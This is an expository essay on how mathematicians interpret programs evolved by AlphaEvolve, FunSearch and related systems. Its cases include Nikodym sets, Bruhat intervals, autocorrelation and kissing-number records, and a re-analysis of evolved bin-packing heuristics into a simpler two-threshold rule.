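A Nikodym set is closely related to a Kakeya set. Every point of the grid, whether or not it is in the set, must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Constructing a small Nikodym set means deleting as many points as possible from the whole grid.

The program that AlphaEvolve wrote for three dimensions deletes eight curved surfaces of the form *z* = *x*^*i* · *y*, where *i* is a nonzero integer from −4 to 4 and *x* and *y* are nonzero. Each surface has about *p*² points, and numerical tests suggested that the remaining *p*³ − 8*p*² or so points still form a Nikodym set. Georgiev and colleagues call these surfaces complicated and "high-degree", and say that Deep Think had trouble analysing them. Terence Tao, one of the four co-authors, calls them low-degree in a follow-up paper, *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025). The degrees run from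 2 to 5, which is low compared with *p* but still awkward for a proof.

According to Tao, Deep Think then replaced the 4 with an adjustable number and gave an informal argument for deleting about 2*p*² log *p* points. A typical line misses a surface of degree *D* with roughly the probability that shuffling *D* cards leaves none of them in its original place. This probability is 1/2 for *D* = 2 and 1/3 for *D* = 3, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as *D* grows. About *p*² lines pass through each point. Deleting *k* surfaces should leave roughly *p*² × (1/e)^*k* of these lines intact, which is more than one as long as *k* is below 2 log *p*.

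People then noticed that deleting the same number of points completely at random works just as well, which is easy to prove, so the evolved surfaces had no demonstrated advantage. They also noticed that surfaces of degree 2 are the best choice, because a line has the highest chance of missing them. Using 1/2 instead of 1/e for that chance in the same estimate allows about 44% more surfaces.

This improved version had a flaw, which Deep Think identified. A quadratic equation usually has two solutions or none. A line through a point on a deleted surface therefore usually meets the surface a second time, which spoils the line. Tao got around this by putting some randomly chosen points back and repairing the few remaining failures one by one. The resulting theorem is weaker than the estimate but better than random deletion:

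| Method in three dimensions | Points deleted | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 2.00 *p*² log *p* | proved |
| Random surfaces of degree 2, with repairs | 2.44 *p*² log *p* | proved |
| Random surfaces of degree 2 | 2.89 *p*² log *p* | conjectured |

Deep Think and people worked out the explanation over several rounds. The final theorem uses only the program's general idea of deleting surfaces, and didn't have to keep any of the eight surfaces. Tao describes the proofs as entirely human, with a simplification by the mathematician Will Sawin, but says the AI output was instrumental in finding them. Evidently, a program can help people find an explanation that the program itself doesn't contain.

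In the two-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve's result depended heavily on what people told it. Mathematicians already knew how to delete about *q*^(3/2) points in number systems with *q* elements, where *q* is a perfect square. Without hints, AlphaEvolve deleted only about *q* log *q*. After Georgiev and colleagues told it that the better result was possible, it soon found constructions that delete on the order of *q*^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known result. One of these constructions removes a family of parallel parabolas. Tao gives a short proof that it works once some random points are put back, and thanks Ferdinand Ihringer for noticing that it is a special case of a known construction.

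In another run, AlphaEvolve reproduced a complicated construction from a paper and slightly improved it with tricks that happen to work for small primes. Averaging over many sizes therefore doesn't remove all accidental detail from a program.

### A pattern in permutations

*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of people learning a theorem from an evolved program. Jordan Ellenberg, the FunSearch co-author, and four other mathematicians were studying permutations, which are ways of ordering *n* items. One permutation is below another in the Bruhat order if you can get from the first to the second by swapping pairs of items, with every swap increasing the number of pairs that are out of order. The permutations between two given ones form an interval. The researchers wanted intervals with a large *d*-invariant, which roughly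 measures the interval's complexity.

The researchers started with FunSearch and scored programs on one size at a time. A run for *n* = 11 found a program that scored 17, but the same program did badly for *n* = 13. A new run for *n* = 13 changed one expression from `n // 3` to `n // 4`, where `//` means division rounded down, and reached 21. The first expression equals 3 when *n* = 11, and the second equals 3 when *n* = 13. The researchers tried other values by hand, found that 3 always seemed best, and got a program that scored 2*n* − 5 for every *n* they tested. A constant and a formula that equals it at one size get the same score at that size, but a person could work out the constant by comparing the two programs. The result was no better than the constructions they already had.

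Ellenberg and colleagues averaged AlphaEvolve's scores over all sizes from 10 to 50 and asked for a general construction in the prompt. After several hours the scores still grew in proportion to *n*, but by the next morning they grew faster than that. The new program was about 50 lines long, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Much of it did nothing useful. Ellenberg and colleagues believe that one search routine almost never ran, and another part searched through many recursive constructions but always chose the same one.

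According to Quanta Magazine, Ellenberg realised that the program shrinks to about five lines when *n* is a power of 2. It then returns two permutations, the first of which comes from writing each position in binary and reversing the digits. For *n* = 8, position 3 is 011 in binary, which becomes 110, or 6. The first permutation is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the second is the same list backwards.

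Ellenberg and colleagues say they found this pattern after inspecting the program. They had already discovered the same two permutations for *n* = 8 themselves without noticing it. This is close to a natural experiment on whether reading the code helps, but an imperfect one, because they had previously had the permutations for only one relevant size. Lists for 16 and 32 might have revealed the pattern even without the code.

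The search also produced programs that computed these permutations directly, but it dropped them because they did very badly when *n* was not a power of 2. The winning program came from a different line of descent. Averaging over all sizes therefore favoured a long program that did fairly well everywhere over programs that contained the key idea more plainly. To fix this, Ellenberg and colleagues suggest crediting each size with the best score at that size or any smaller one, since the largest possible *d*-invariant never falls as *n* grows.

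### What the pattern means

The program had been searching for large *d*-invariants, but the researchers noticed that for *n* = 8 and *n* = 16, a polynomial attached to the interval had exactly the form it would have if the interval were a hypercube. In a hypercube, a series of independent yes-or-no choices specifies each permutation, and changing one answer from no to yes moves one step up the order. To prove that the pattern holds for every power of 2, the researchers needed to know which permutations lie between the two that the program returns. These are the *dyadically well-distributed* permutations.

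For *n* = 4, draw a permutation as a grid with one mark in each column, showing which value is in that position. The program's first permutation, 0, 2, 1, 3, looks like this:

```
value 0    X  .  |  .  .
value 1    .  .  |  X  .
           ------+------
value 2    .  X  |  .  .
value 3    .  .  |  .  X

position   0  1     2  3
```

A permutation of four items is dyadically well-distributed if each quarter of the grid contains exactly one mark. The permutation 0, 1, 2, 3 fails because the top left quarter has two. Of the 24 permutations, 16 qualify, and the answers to four questions determine each of them:

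- Are the first two entries in descending order?
- Are the last two entries in descending order?
- Does 1 come before 0?
- Does 3 come before 2?

Answering no to everything gives 0, 2, 1, 3, and answering yes to everything gives 3, 1, 2, 0, which are the program's two permutations. The 16 permutations form a four-dimensional hypercube. For larger powers of 2, the same condition applies to every rectangular block with *n* cells and sides that are powers of 2. With *n* = 2^*m*, the hypercube has dimension *m* × 2^(*m*−1), which is 80 for *n* = 32. An earlier construction by Nathan Reading gives 46, and the gap widens as *n* grows.

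This is an explanation in the full sense. It covers infinitely many cases, and Ellenberg and colleagues extend it from powers of 2 to powers of any whole number. It also connects the problem to a method used in mathematical finance for spreading sample points evenly. People worked all of this out within a few days of seeing the program. The code showed them the pair of permutations in a form that made the pattern visible, but it did not contain the hypercube or the condition on blocks.

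They doubt it is a coincidence that the same program was easy to interpret, worked for every relevant size and greatly improved on earlier results. By contrast, they say the size of FunSearch's 512-point cap set may have no satisfying explanation. The Bruhat problem had also received much less attention than most problems researchers give these systems, so a simple and much better construction may have been easier to find.

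Three other papers from 2026 use evolved programs mainly for experiments. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* and *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* describe AlphaEvolve as an "experimental engine" for mathematicians. The first warns that, without a carefully graded score, the search tends to stall or exploit loopholes in the evaluator. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* uses AlphaEvolve to gather evidence for two conjectures about the number of ways to divide certain ordered sets into chains. The programs could run for only two minutes and found too few of these divisions in the larger sets, so the number appears to fall as the sets grow, whether or not it actually does.

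## Programs that run a search

The Kakeya, Nikodym and Bruhat programs each build an object by following a rule. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted only the best construction and didn't mind whether the program was interpretable, they had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for one within a time limit. They call this search mode.

### How search mode works

The language model writes improvers, which are programs that take the best construction so far and try to make it better:

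```
best = any valid construction
repeat:
    the model writes a new improver
    the evaluator runs it on best for, say, 100 seconds
    its score = the score of the best construction it returns
    if that beats best, it replaces best
```

Programs that run a search can test constructions faster because they don't need a slow call to the language model for each one. A program that builds its object directly gives only one construction per call. If a computer needs 20 microseconds to change one number in a construction and compute the new score, an improver can try five million changes in 100 seconds from a single call.

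Georgiev and colleagues came to search mode after an earlier approach did badly. On the project's first problem, they asked AlphaEvolve to suggest a function directly, then scored thousands of simple variations on every suggestion to get more out of each call. This failed partly because they had fixed the list of variations in advance. In search mode, AlphaEvolve also evolves the method for trying variations.

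Early in a run, the best improvers tend to explore widely. Later ones make small adjustments suited to the particular problem. The record usually comes from a chain of specialised improvers, so understanding how it was reached requires the whole chain. Most of the last program's score comes from the construction it started with. The program itself might change only the sixth decimal place, and might do badly from a random start.

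Georgiev and colleagues write that programs evolved in this way "can not easily be interpreted", although people can still study the constructions.

### A rule and a search for the same answer

A small example shows what a reader loses. The task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to *n* so that no two of them add up to a third, where the two may be the same number. Here are two programs for it:

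```python
def by_rule(n):
    return {k for k in range(1, n + 1) if 2 * k > n}

def by_search(n, seconds):
    best, stop = set(), time() + seconds
    while time() < stop:
        flips = sample(range(1, n + 1), randint(1, 3))
        new = best ^ set(flips)
        if sum_free(new) and len(new) >= len(best):
            best = new
    return best
```

For *n* = 10, `by_rule` returns 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The condition in the code shows why this works. Two numbers above *n*/2 always add up to more than *n*.

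`by_search` moves up to three random numbers into or out of the set, and keeps the change if the set is still valid and no smaller. Given a second or so, it will almost certainly find five numbers too, the most possible. They may be 6 to 10, but also 5 to 9, or 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

Both programs are readable, but only the `sum_free` test in the second is specific to this problem. With a different test, the same loop would search for sets that avoid some other pattern.

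A reader can learn more from the output than from the loop. The odd numbers work because two odd numbers add up to an even one. Neither program contains this idea, but a person could discover it by running the search a few times and looking at the results.

### An irregular record

The autocorrelation problem that Georgiev and colleagues used for many of their tests is easiest to state in terms of probability. If two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution between −1/4 and 1/4 and added, how low can the highest point of the sum's probability density be? The answer matters for the study of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

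If all numbers are equally likely, the peak is 2. The density 1/√(2*x* + 1/2) lowers it to π/2, or about 1.571. A short calculation shows that the density of the sum is exactly π/2 from −1/2 to 0 and falls after that, so it has a long plateau instead of a sharp peak. Mathematicians once conjectured that no density could give a lower peak.

Even a step function with ten steps can do better, and numerical searches had brought the peak down to about 1.510 before AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve about a method from the earlier work, which picks a promising direction in which to change the heights of the steps and then moves the best distance in that direction. AlphaEvolve produced searches that use "cubic backtracking", a way of shortening moves that go too far, and these lowered the peak to 1.5032. A few dollars' worth of calls to a small language model was enough to beat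 the old bound.

A reader of these programs can learn how they choose a direction and a distance. The result is a list of 1,319 heights that looks highly irregular when plotted, and nobody has explained why those heights do well. Damek Davis later compared optimisation methods thoroughly but could not improve on the list.

Other systems have since done so. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, present TTT-Discover, which keeps training the language model while it works on a problem. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and discuss them. It held the lowest value in their table of May 2026:

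| Source of the density | Peak | Form |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers equally likely | 2 | one constant |
| Once conjectured to be best | 1.5708 | one short formula |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.5032 | 1,319 steps |
| TTT-Discover | 1.5028629 | 30,000 steps |
| EinsteinArena | 1.5028609 | step function |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the early programs in their run followed the slope of the score and reached about 1.510. Later programs mostly used linear programming, a standard way to optimise under many simple constraints, and reached about 1.504. The remaining progress came from concentrating on the places where the density of the sum is close to its peak.

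People could learn this useful advice about searching by reading the programs, and it would help with many problems where the goal is the lowest possible maximum. But it doesn't explain why the record function has its shape, or show whether a simpler function would do as well.

People can still check such a function without understanding it. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the TTT-Discover results, calls the check straightforward because a computer only has to evaluate the sum's density at a finite number of points.

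The check still has to use the right formula. In a related problem, the function may take negative values, and the "peak" can mean either the largest value or the largest absolute value. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which presents an open system similar to TTT-Discover, points out that AlphaEvolve's reported bound of 1.4557 used a formula for the largest value. The same function scores much worse when measured by the largest absolute value. Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions as separate problems, with bounds of 1.4557 and 1.4688. A reader looking at the function's 400 heights could easily miss the difference.

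### Structure that the search didn't show

AlphaEvolve's 11-dimensional kissing configuration also came from search mode. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is 6, the number of equal coins that fit around a central one. In 11 dimensions, the best previously known configuration had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The best proven upper limit is 868.

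The evaluator took a fixed number of directions in which to place the spheres and added up how much each pair overlapped. A program reduced this total almost to zero, and a short mathematical argument then showed that an exact solution existed nearby. The result is 593 directions with 11 coordinates each, or 6,523 decimal numbers. A program that pushes overlapping spheres apart would look much the same in 10 or 12 dimensions, so it is unlikely to show what is special about this arrangement.

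The record is now 604, and it came from studying the numbers. According to Bianchi and colleagues, agents on EinsteinArena first had an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped very slightly. One agent adjusted it until the pairs that should touch almost exactly touched. The agent then found that most of the inner products (numbers that give the angle between two directions) were very close to simple whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. Rounding them gave an exact arrangement that the verifier could certify.

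The same rounding trick led to 600 spheres. An agent then compared the configurations with 594 to 600 spheres and found that they all shared 496 directions, which form a highly structured core. This suggested searching a larger family for exact constructions, and that search produced one with 604 spheres. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) still listed 604 as the best result in September.

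Bianchi and colleagues classified 34% of the posts about this problem as attempts to find hidden structure in the numbers, such as repeated distances, symmetries and coordinates close to whole numbers. The agents worked from submitted configurations and each other's comments, and the site doesn't require anyone to submit the program that produced a configuration. This is a good example of learning from a machine's output, although other machines did most of the learning, and the output had to contain structure they could find. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that turning numerical searches like these into general constructions and proofs "remains challenging".

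Human readers have also found things in the output that the search missed. AlphaEvolve improved the records for packing 11 and 12 regular hexagons into a larger one. Johann Schellhorn analysed and refined the packings, and noticed that AlphaEvolve's final construction was not completely symmetric.

Novikov and colleagues suspect that rules work better for highly symmetric solutions, because the programs can be short, and that custom searches work better for less symmetric ones. If they are right, search mode is mostly used where there is less to explain, so it doesn't cause all of the obscurity. But the kissing configurations did have structure. We can't tell from an opaque search program whether its answer is irregular because the best answers are irregular or because the search stopped before finding a neater one.

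### Bell curves in the arithmetic Kakeya problem

In one case, the output of opaque programs did help people prove a theorem. The arithmetic Kakeya problem is about entropy, which measures how uncertain a random quantity is. Let *X* and *Y* be random whole numbers that may depend on each other. The problem is to find how large the entropy of *X* − *Y* can be if *X*, *Y* and *X* + *Y* each have entropy at most *h*. It can't exceed 2*h*, because *X* and *Y* together have entropy at most 2*h*. Mathematicians knew that the largest possible ratio of the entropy of *X* − *Y* to *h* lies between 1.77898 and 11/6 (about 1.833).

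Each example of *X* and *Y* gives a lower bound on the ratio. AlphaEvolve improved the known lower bound only in the eighth decimal place. It did better on a version that also limits the entropy of *X* + 2*Y*, raising the lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668. *4-slope Kakeya-type sum-difference constant*, an online table of records, lists a further improvement to 1.67471 in 2026.

Georgiev and colleagues then asked for code that would handle hundreds of versions of the problem at once, hoping to see a general pattern. When they plotted the resulting distributions, many looked like bell curves on a grid of whole numbers.

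This led them to a result about a different family of questions, in which the limits on *X*, *Y* and *X* + *Y* stay the same but the quantity of interest is the entropy of *bX* + *aY*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers with no common factor. As *a* or *b* grows, the largest possible ratio approaches 2, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log(2 + |*a*| + |*b*|). Tao (2025) develops this and related results in *Sum-difference exponents for boundedly many slopes, and rational complexity*, and credits the AlphaEvolve experiments with inspiring the work.

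Half of the result has a short proof. Let *N* be the larger of |*a*| and |*b*|, and choose *X* and *Y* independently and uniformly from 0 to *N* − 1. Each has entropy log *N*. Their sum takes only 2*N* − 1 values, so its entropy is at most log(2*N* − 1). But different pairs always give different values of *bX* + *aY*, because *a* and *b* have no common factor and the range is too short for two pairs to coincide. The entropy of *bX* + *aY* is therefore 2 log *N*, and the ratio is at least

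```
2 log N / log(2N − 1)
```

This is about 1.82 for *N* = 1,000 and 1.90 for *N* = 1,000,000. The important idea is to spread *X* and *Y* widely, but not so widely that different pairs give the same result. A bell curve is one way to do that, and probably a more efficient one. With the right correlation, *X*, *Y* and *X* + *Y* all have the same spread, so none of the three limits is wasted.

Georgiev and colleagues say that the evolved constructions directly inspired this half of the theorem. They guessed the other half, that the ratio can't get closer to 2 than this, and proved it with existing methods. Having many related outputs that were simple enough to recognise from a picture helped, but the programs that produced them didn't have to be readable. A single irregular function with thousands of steps is much less helpful, even if its score is a record.

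Finding examples also cannot establish an upper bound on the ratio in the original question, because that requires a proof covering every possible *X* and *Y*. Farnamfar (2026), in *A New Record for the Katz–Tao Sum–Difference Exponent*, proves that the ratio is at most about 1.82635, which is below 11/6.

### Optimisers and stored answers

Published descriptions suggest that numerical optimisers and stored solutions are both common in winning programs, though there doesn't seem to be a systematic count. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that, in their mathematical problems, the programs "most often" use optimisation algorithms to improve a construction. For one problem posed by Paul Erdős, the winning program combined three such algorithms and produced an asymmetric function with 600 steps, compared with 51 in the best function found by a person.

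The type of problem encourages programs that run a search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* treats code as the solution when the task is to write a fast program for a graphics chip. In its mathematical problems, the solution is a step function, and code is only a way to find it. Code is also only a way to find the solution in many of AlphaEvolve's problems. Of those listed in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), three require the heights of a step function, and two others require 22 or 32 coordinates.

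Stored answers can enter a search in several ways. The ThetaEvolve system started one run from AlphaEvolve's finished autocorrelation function and improved its score from 1.50317 to 1.50314, so the starting function already had nearly all of the final quality. AlphaEvolve's programs for spacing points evenly on a sphere often had separate code for particular small numbers of points, followed by a general optimiser. Georgiev and colleagues say the optimisers could become long or obscure, and asking for shorter ones or allowing less search time helped.

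Programs can still rely on a numerical optimiser when the search asks for readable ones. For a similar problem about electric charges on a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues asked for short, readable programs that would work for up to 500 charges. Most of the programs still placed the charges by a simple rule and then improved their positions numerically. The researchers note that this numerical step makes it hard to work out how the programs behave as the number of charges grows.

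A simpler program may also find the same answer. One problem is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's program finds a starting arrangement with simulated annealing, a type of random search, while TTT-Discover's program starts from a simple grid. Their totals are 2.635982 and 2.635983, respectively. If such different programs reach practically the same total, the details of either one can't be why the packing is good.

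One problem allows a rough comparison between a search and a readable rule. A row of thin triangles leans at steadily changing angles, and the aim is to slide them sideways so that together they cover as little area as possible. A construction by Uri Keich places each triangle according to the binary digits of its number. In search mode, AlphaEvolve took one or two hours to find arrangements that cover less area, but they are irregular and don't repeat the same pattern at different scales. Georgiev and colleagues then asked for concise, human-readable programs that avoided black-box optimisation. For large numbers of triangles, these programs did worse than Keich's construction. They improved after the researchers suggested his construction as a starting point, so the main idea in the readable programs came from a person.

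Readable search code can help people improve the search. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) describes an evolved optimiser for a second autocorrelation problem, where the goal is to make the density of the sum as close as possible to a flat-topped block. A human expert made three changes to the optimiser so that it could refine a highly irregular function with 50,000 steps that AlphaEvolve had produced. The modified optimiser started at the function's own resolution and went up to 1.6 million steps, no longer removed very small heights, and could run for longer before stopping.

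The expert had to understand the code well enough to see what was limiting its performance. But the changes concern resolution, rounding and running time, and would make sense for many other functions. It is still unknown why this function scores so well.

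## Re-examining the evolved bin-packing heuristics

In bin packing, the evolved heuristic is itself the result, so people have no separate construction to study when the code is hard to follow. FunSearch's heuristics use clearly fewer bins than first fit and best fit on the kinds of items they were evolved for. Herrmann and Pallez accept this, but doubt that anyone could have learned why by reading the code. Their case is strong for one heuristic and much weaker for another. While making it, they found a simpler rule that works at least as well.

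### What FunSearch found

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested two kinds of problem. In the OR datasets, which come from a public library of test problems, bins hold 150 units and items have whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely. OR1 has the fewest items and OR4 the most. In the Weibull datasets, bins hold 100 units and the sizes follow a hump-shaped curve, with most of them between 20 and 65. The table shows how many more bins each heuristic used than a lower bound for someone who knows all the items in advance:

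| Dataset | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For 100,000 Weibull items, the lower bound is roughly 40,000 bins. Best fit exceeds that bound by about 1,500 bins, and the evolved heuristic exceeds it by about a dozen.

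The bin-packing results depended less on luck than the cap set results did. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch ten separate times on the Weibull problem, and every run produced a heuristic that beat both standard rules. The average excess was 0.44% on 10,000 items. FunSearch evolved the OR heuristic on sequences of only 120 items and the Weibull heuristic on only five sequences of 5,000, and both did better on longer sequences.

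The researchers noticed that several of the heuristics use the same strategy. Unlike best fit, these heuristics put an item into the fullest bin that can hold it only if the item almost fills that bin. Otherwise, they usually choose a bin with more room. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, this avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

### A rule that is visible in the code

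Herrmann and Pallez call the best OR heuristic c12 and the best Weibull heuristic c14, after their places in the FunSearch supplement. c12 is a list of if/else statements that give each bin a score based on the gap, meaning the space left in the bin after adding the item:

| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
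| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 62 units free, another has 75, and a third is empty, with 150. Placing the item would leave gaps of 2, 15 and 90 units, respectively. The bins' scores are 4, 0.97 and 0.99, so the item goes into the first bin.

Without that bin, the item would go into the empty one, because 0.99 is higher than 0.97. Best fit would choose the bin with 75 units free and leave 15, too few for any later item, since the smallest has size 20. c12 leaves this bin open for an item of 68 to 75, which nearly fills it, or one of at most 53, which leaves at least 22 units.

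An empty bin is always available, and no item is larger than 100, so there is always a bin with a score of 0.99. c12 therefore never chooses a bin that would have a gap of 8 to 21. The scores between 0.9 and 0.98 have no effect as long as they stay below 0.99, even though they look like a careful ranking. Herrmann and Pallez point out that five of the eleven branches can be deleted without changing any decision.

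They simplify c12 to best fit for gaps of up to 7 and first fit for gaps of at least 22. On 1,000 sequences of 500 items, the simplified rule used as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases, and the difference was always less than two bins. Both used about 2% fewer bins than best fit.

So c12 is readable, and a careful reader can predict its placements. The reason for the upper threshold is that no item is smaller than 20. The code doesn't include this reason, but anyone who knows the item sizes can work it out. Herrmann and Pallez call c12's performance relatively easy to interpret.

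The short heuristic printed in the main FunSearch paper matches the researchers' description less well. It heavily penalises the fullest bin with room if the fit isn't tight, but no other bin. If an item of size 60 arrives when two bins have 75 and 76 units free, the heuristic passes over the first and puts the item into the second, leaving a gap of 16 that no item can fill, whereas c12 would open a new bin. The line-by-line comments in the code are accurate, but a reader who relied on the general description would get this case wrong. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) reports an excess of 3.84% for the short heuristic on OR4, better than best fit but worse than c12's 2.47%.

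### Thresholds that a reader has to calculate

The FunSearch supplement also contains what it calls a simple heuristic for the OR datasets. With shorter variable names, it looks like this:

```python
x = 1.56 * space - item - 4 * log(space) + 0.16
x[x > item] = 0.56 * item
return -x
```

Every line is easy to read, but it's hard to see how the heuristic packs. For an item of size 60, calculating the score of every possible bin gives this result:

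- If any bin would have a gap of 10 or less, the heuristic chooses the fullest.
- It never chooses a bin that would have a gap of 11 to 28.
- All bins with a gap of 29 or more get the same score, so the skeleton takes the first.

This is c12's strategy with slightly different thresholds. But the numbers 10 and 28 don't appear in the code, and both change with the size of the item.

A heuristic from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), works in a similar way. EoH, which Fei Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, evolves each program together with a description in words. Its heuristic for Weibull items combines exponentials, a square root and several constants, and Herrmann and Pallez find it hard to explain.

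Some algebra makes the heuristic easier to understand. If placing an item of size *s* would leave a gap of *g*, the exponential part of the score matters only when the item fits almost perfectly. Otherwise, the score for most items depends on *s*√*g*/(*s* + *g*), which is highest when *g* = *s*. The heuristic therefore favours bins that would still have room for another item of the same size. For an item of size 40, it first chooses a bin where the gap would be 0 or 1, then one where the gap would be close to 40. It uses an empty bin rather than leave a gap of 2 to 26.

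A patient reader can therefore predict where each heuristic will put an item. Predicting that the heuristics beat best fit is harder, because the result depends on which items arrive, and neither program contains this information.

### Where reading c14 stops

c14 has only three lines of calculation. Here `space` lists the free space in every bin with room for the item, in a fixed order with the empty bins last:

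```python
f = (space - 100)**2 / item + space**2 / item**2 + space**2 / item**3
f[space > item] *= -1
f[1:] -= f[:-1]
```

The first term is usually the largest, so *f* is roughly the square of the amount already in the bin, divided by the item's size. It is high for full bins and low for empty ones. The second line makes the score negative for every bin except one that the item would fill exactly. If the program ended there, it would use an exact fit when there was one and almost always open a new bin otherwise.

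The third line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. An exact fit still wins, but all other choices now depend on the order of the bins. For example, suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two bins in use have 70 and 45 units free:

| Order of the two bins | Score of the first | Score of the second | Score of the first empty bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
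| 70, then 45 | −25.6 | −51.3 | 70.5 | new bin |
| 45, then 70 | −76.9 | 51.3 | 19.2 | the bin with 70 free |

The two cases differ only in the order of the bins. A reader can state the rule for a single decision, which is roughly to choose a bin that is much emptier than the one before it. But the bin before it depends on how the program packed all the earlier items, and also on the size of the new item, because the skeleton leaves out bins that are too full for it. A reader can't easily tell from the code what kind of packing results. Herrmann and Pallez say that interpretation based on the code alone can go no further.

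The formula favours nearly empty bins, so the researchers compared c14 with worst fit, which puts each item into the emptiest bin already in use that has room for it. They packed 50,000 items, with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, using c14 and checked at every step what worst fit would have done. When both rules used an existing bin, they usually chose the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit would have used an existing one.

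The researchers then looked at the bins that worst fit would have used in those cases, and found that most would have had a gap of less than about 20. This led them to a rough description of c14:

- If an item fits a bin exactly, put it there.
- Otherwise, put it into the emptiest bin in use, as long as this leaves more than about 20 units.
- Otherwise, open a new bin.

The threshold of 20 appears nowhere in the code and can't be calculated from the formula for a single item. It emerges from long sequences of placements. The description is also only approximate. In the first row of the table above, c14 opens a new bin even though the bin with 70 units free would still have 30 left after taking the item. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that the difference between their description and c14 is not negligible.

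They argue that this was no different from studying a black box, a system whose inner workings are hidden. That is nearly true of c14, but the formula did suggest the comparison with worst fit. They also report only the experiments that succeeded. They say that understanding c14 took several attempts and expertise in scheduling.

Later in the paper, they write that the patterns they identified "are not explicitly encoded in the generated heuristics". This doesn't apply to c12, whose code contains both 7 and 21.

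### The two-threshold rule

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that all three heuristics they studied rely on the same principle, which they turned into a rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b*:

```
1. If any bin would have a gap of at most a,
   use the one with the smallest gap.
2. Otherwise, use a bin with a gap of at least b.
3. If there is none, open a new bin.
```

If several bins qualify in step 2, the rule chooses by first fit, best fit or worst fit, which gives three versions.

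To see why this works, suppose bins hold 6 units and all items have size 2 or 3. Three 2s or two 3s fill a bin, but a 2 and a 3 together leave a gap of 1 that no item can fill. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, the rule never puts a 2 and a 3 in the same bin. If twelve items arrive in the order 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, the rule fills five bins completely, while best fit puts each 2 in a bin with a 3 and needs six bins.

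The advantage depends on very small items being rare and on many items arriving. If items of size 1 were common, they could fill the gaps that best fit leaves. If the sequence ended after the first 3 and the first 2, best fit would need one bin and the two-threshold rule would need two. Keeping bins open for better-fitting items requires some extra bins at the end of the sequence, but over a long sequence it saves more bins than it adds.

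Herrmann and Pallez found the same pattern in the evolved heuristics. With fewer than 90 items, c12 does worse than best fit on average, and c14 trails it by even more on short sequences. This also helps explain why FunSearch's lead over best fit grew from OR1 to OR4. Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented the growing lead as evidence that the heuristic generalizes to larger problems. It does generalize, but any rule that saves bins for later items should benefit from a longer sequence.

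The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for each distribution and measured the average saving over 1,000 sequences:

| Items | Step 2 | *a* | *b* | Fewer bins than the evolved heuristic | Fewer bins than best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20–100, all equally likely | first fit | 5 | 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull | worst fit | 1 | 21 | 0.12% (c14), 0.15% (EoH) | 3.39% |

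Packing 500 items with sizes from 20 to 100 takes at least about 200 bins, so the rule saves five or six bins compared with best fit and one or two compared with c12. It beats c14 only slightly but is far easier to state. On the Weibull problem, it also reaches its full advantage after far fewer items than c14 does. Several other pairs of thresholds did about as well, so the result doesn't depend on exact threshold values.

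The tuning took a few minutes on a laptop. Comparing this with FunSearch's long search is not quite fair, because the researchers already knew what kind of rule to tune.

Herrmann and Pallez also report that the best version of their rule beat the evolved heuristics on several other uniform and Weibull distributions. This comparison favours their rule too, because they chose new thresholds for each distribution while c12 and c14 kept their original constants. They acknowledge that their rule is just as specialised once its thresholds are fixed.

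The reason for the thresholds carries over to other distributions of item sizes. In slides for a July talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) gave formulas for choosing the thresholds without a search. For item sizes spread uniformly from *x* to *y*, they set *a* to *x*/3 and *b* to *x* + 1. With *x* = 20, that gives about 7 and 21, the values in c12. About 8.4% of the original Weibull items are smaller than 20, so for other Weibull distributions they set the threshold at the size that 8.4% of items fall below.

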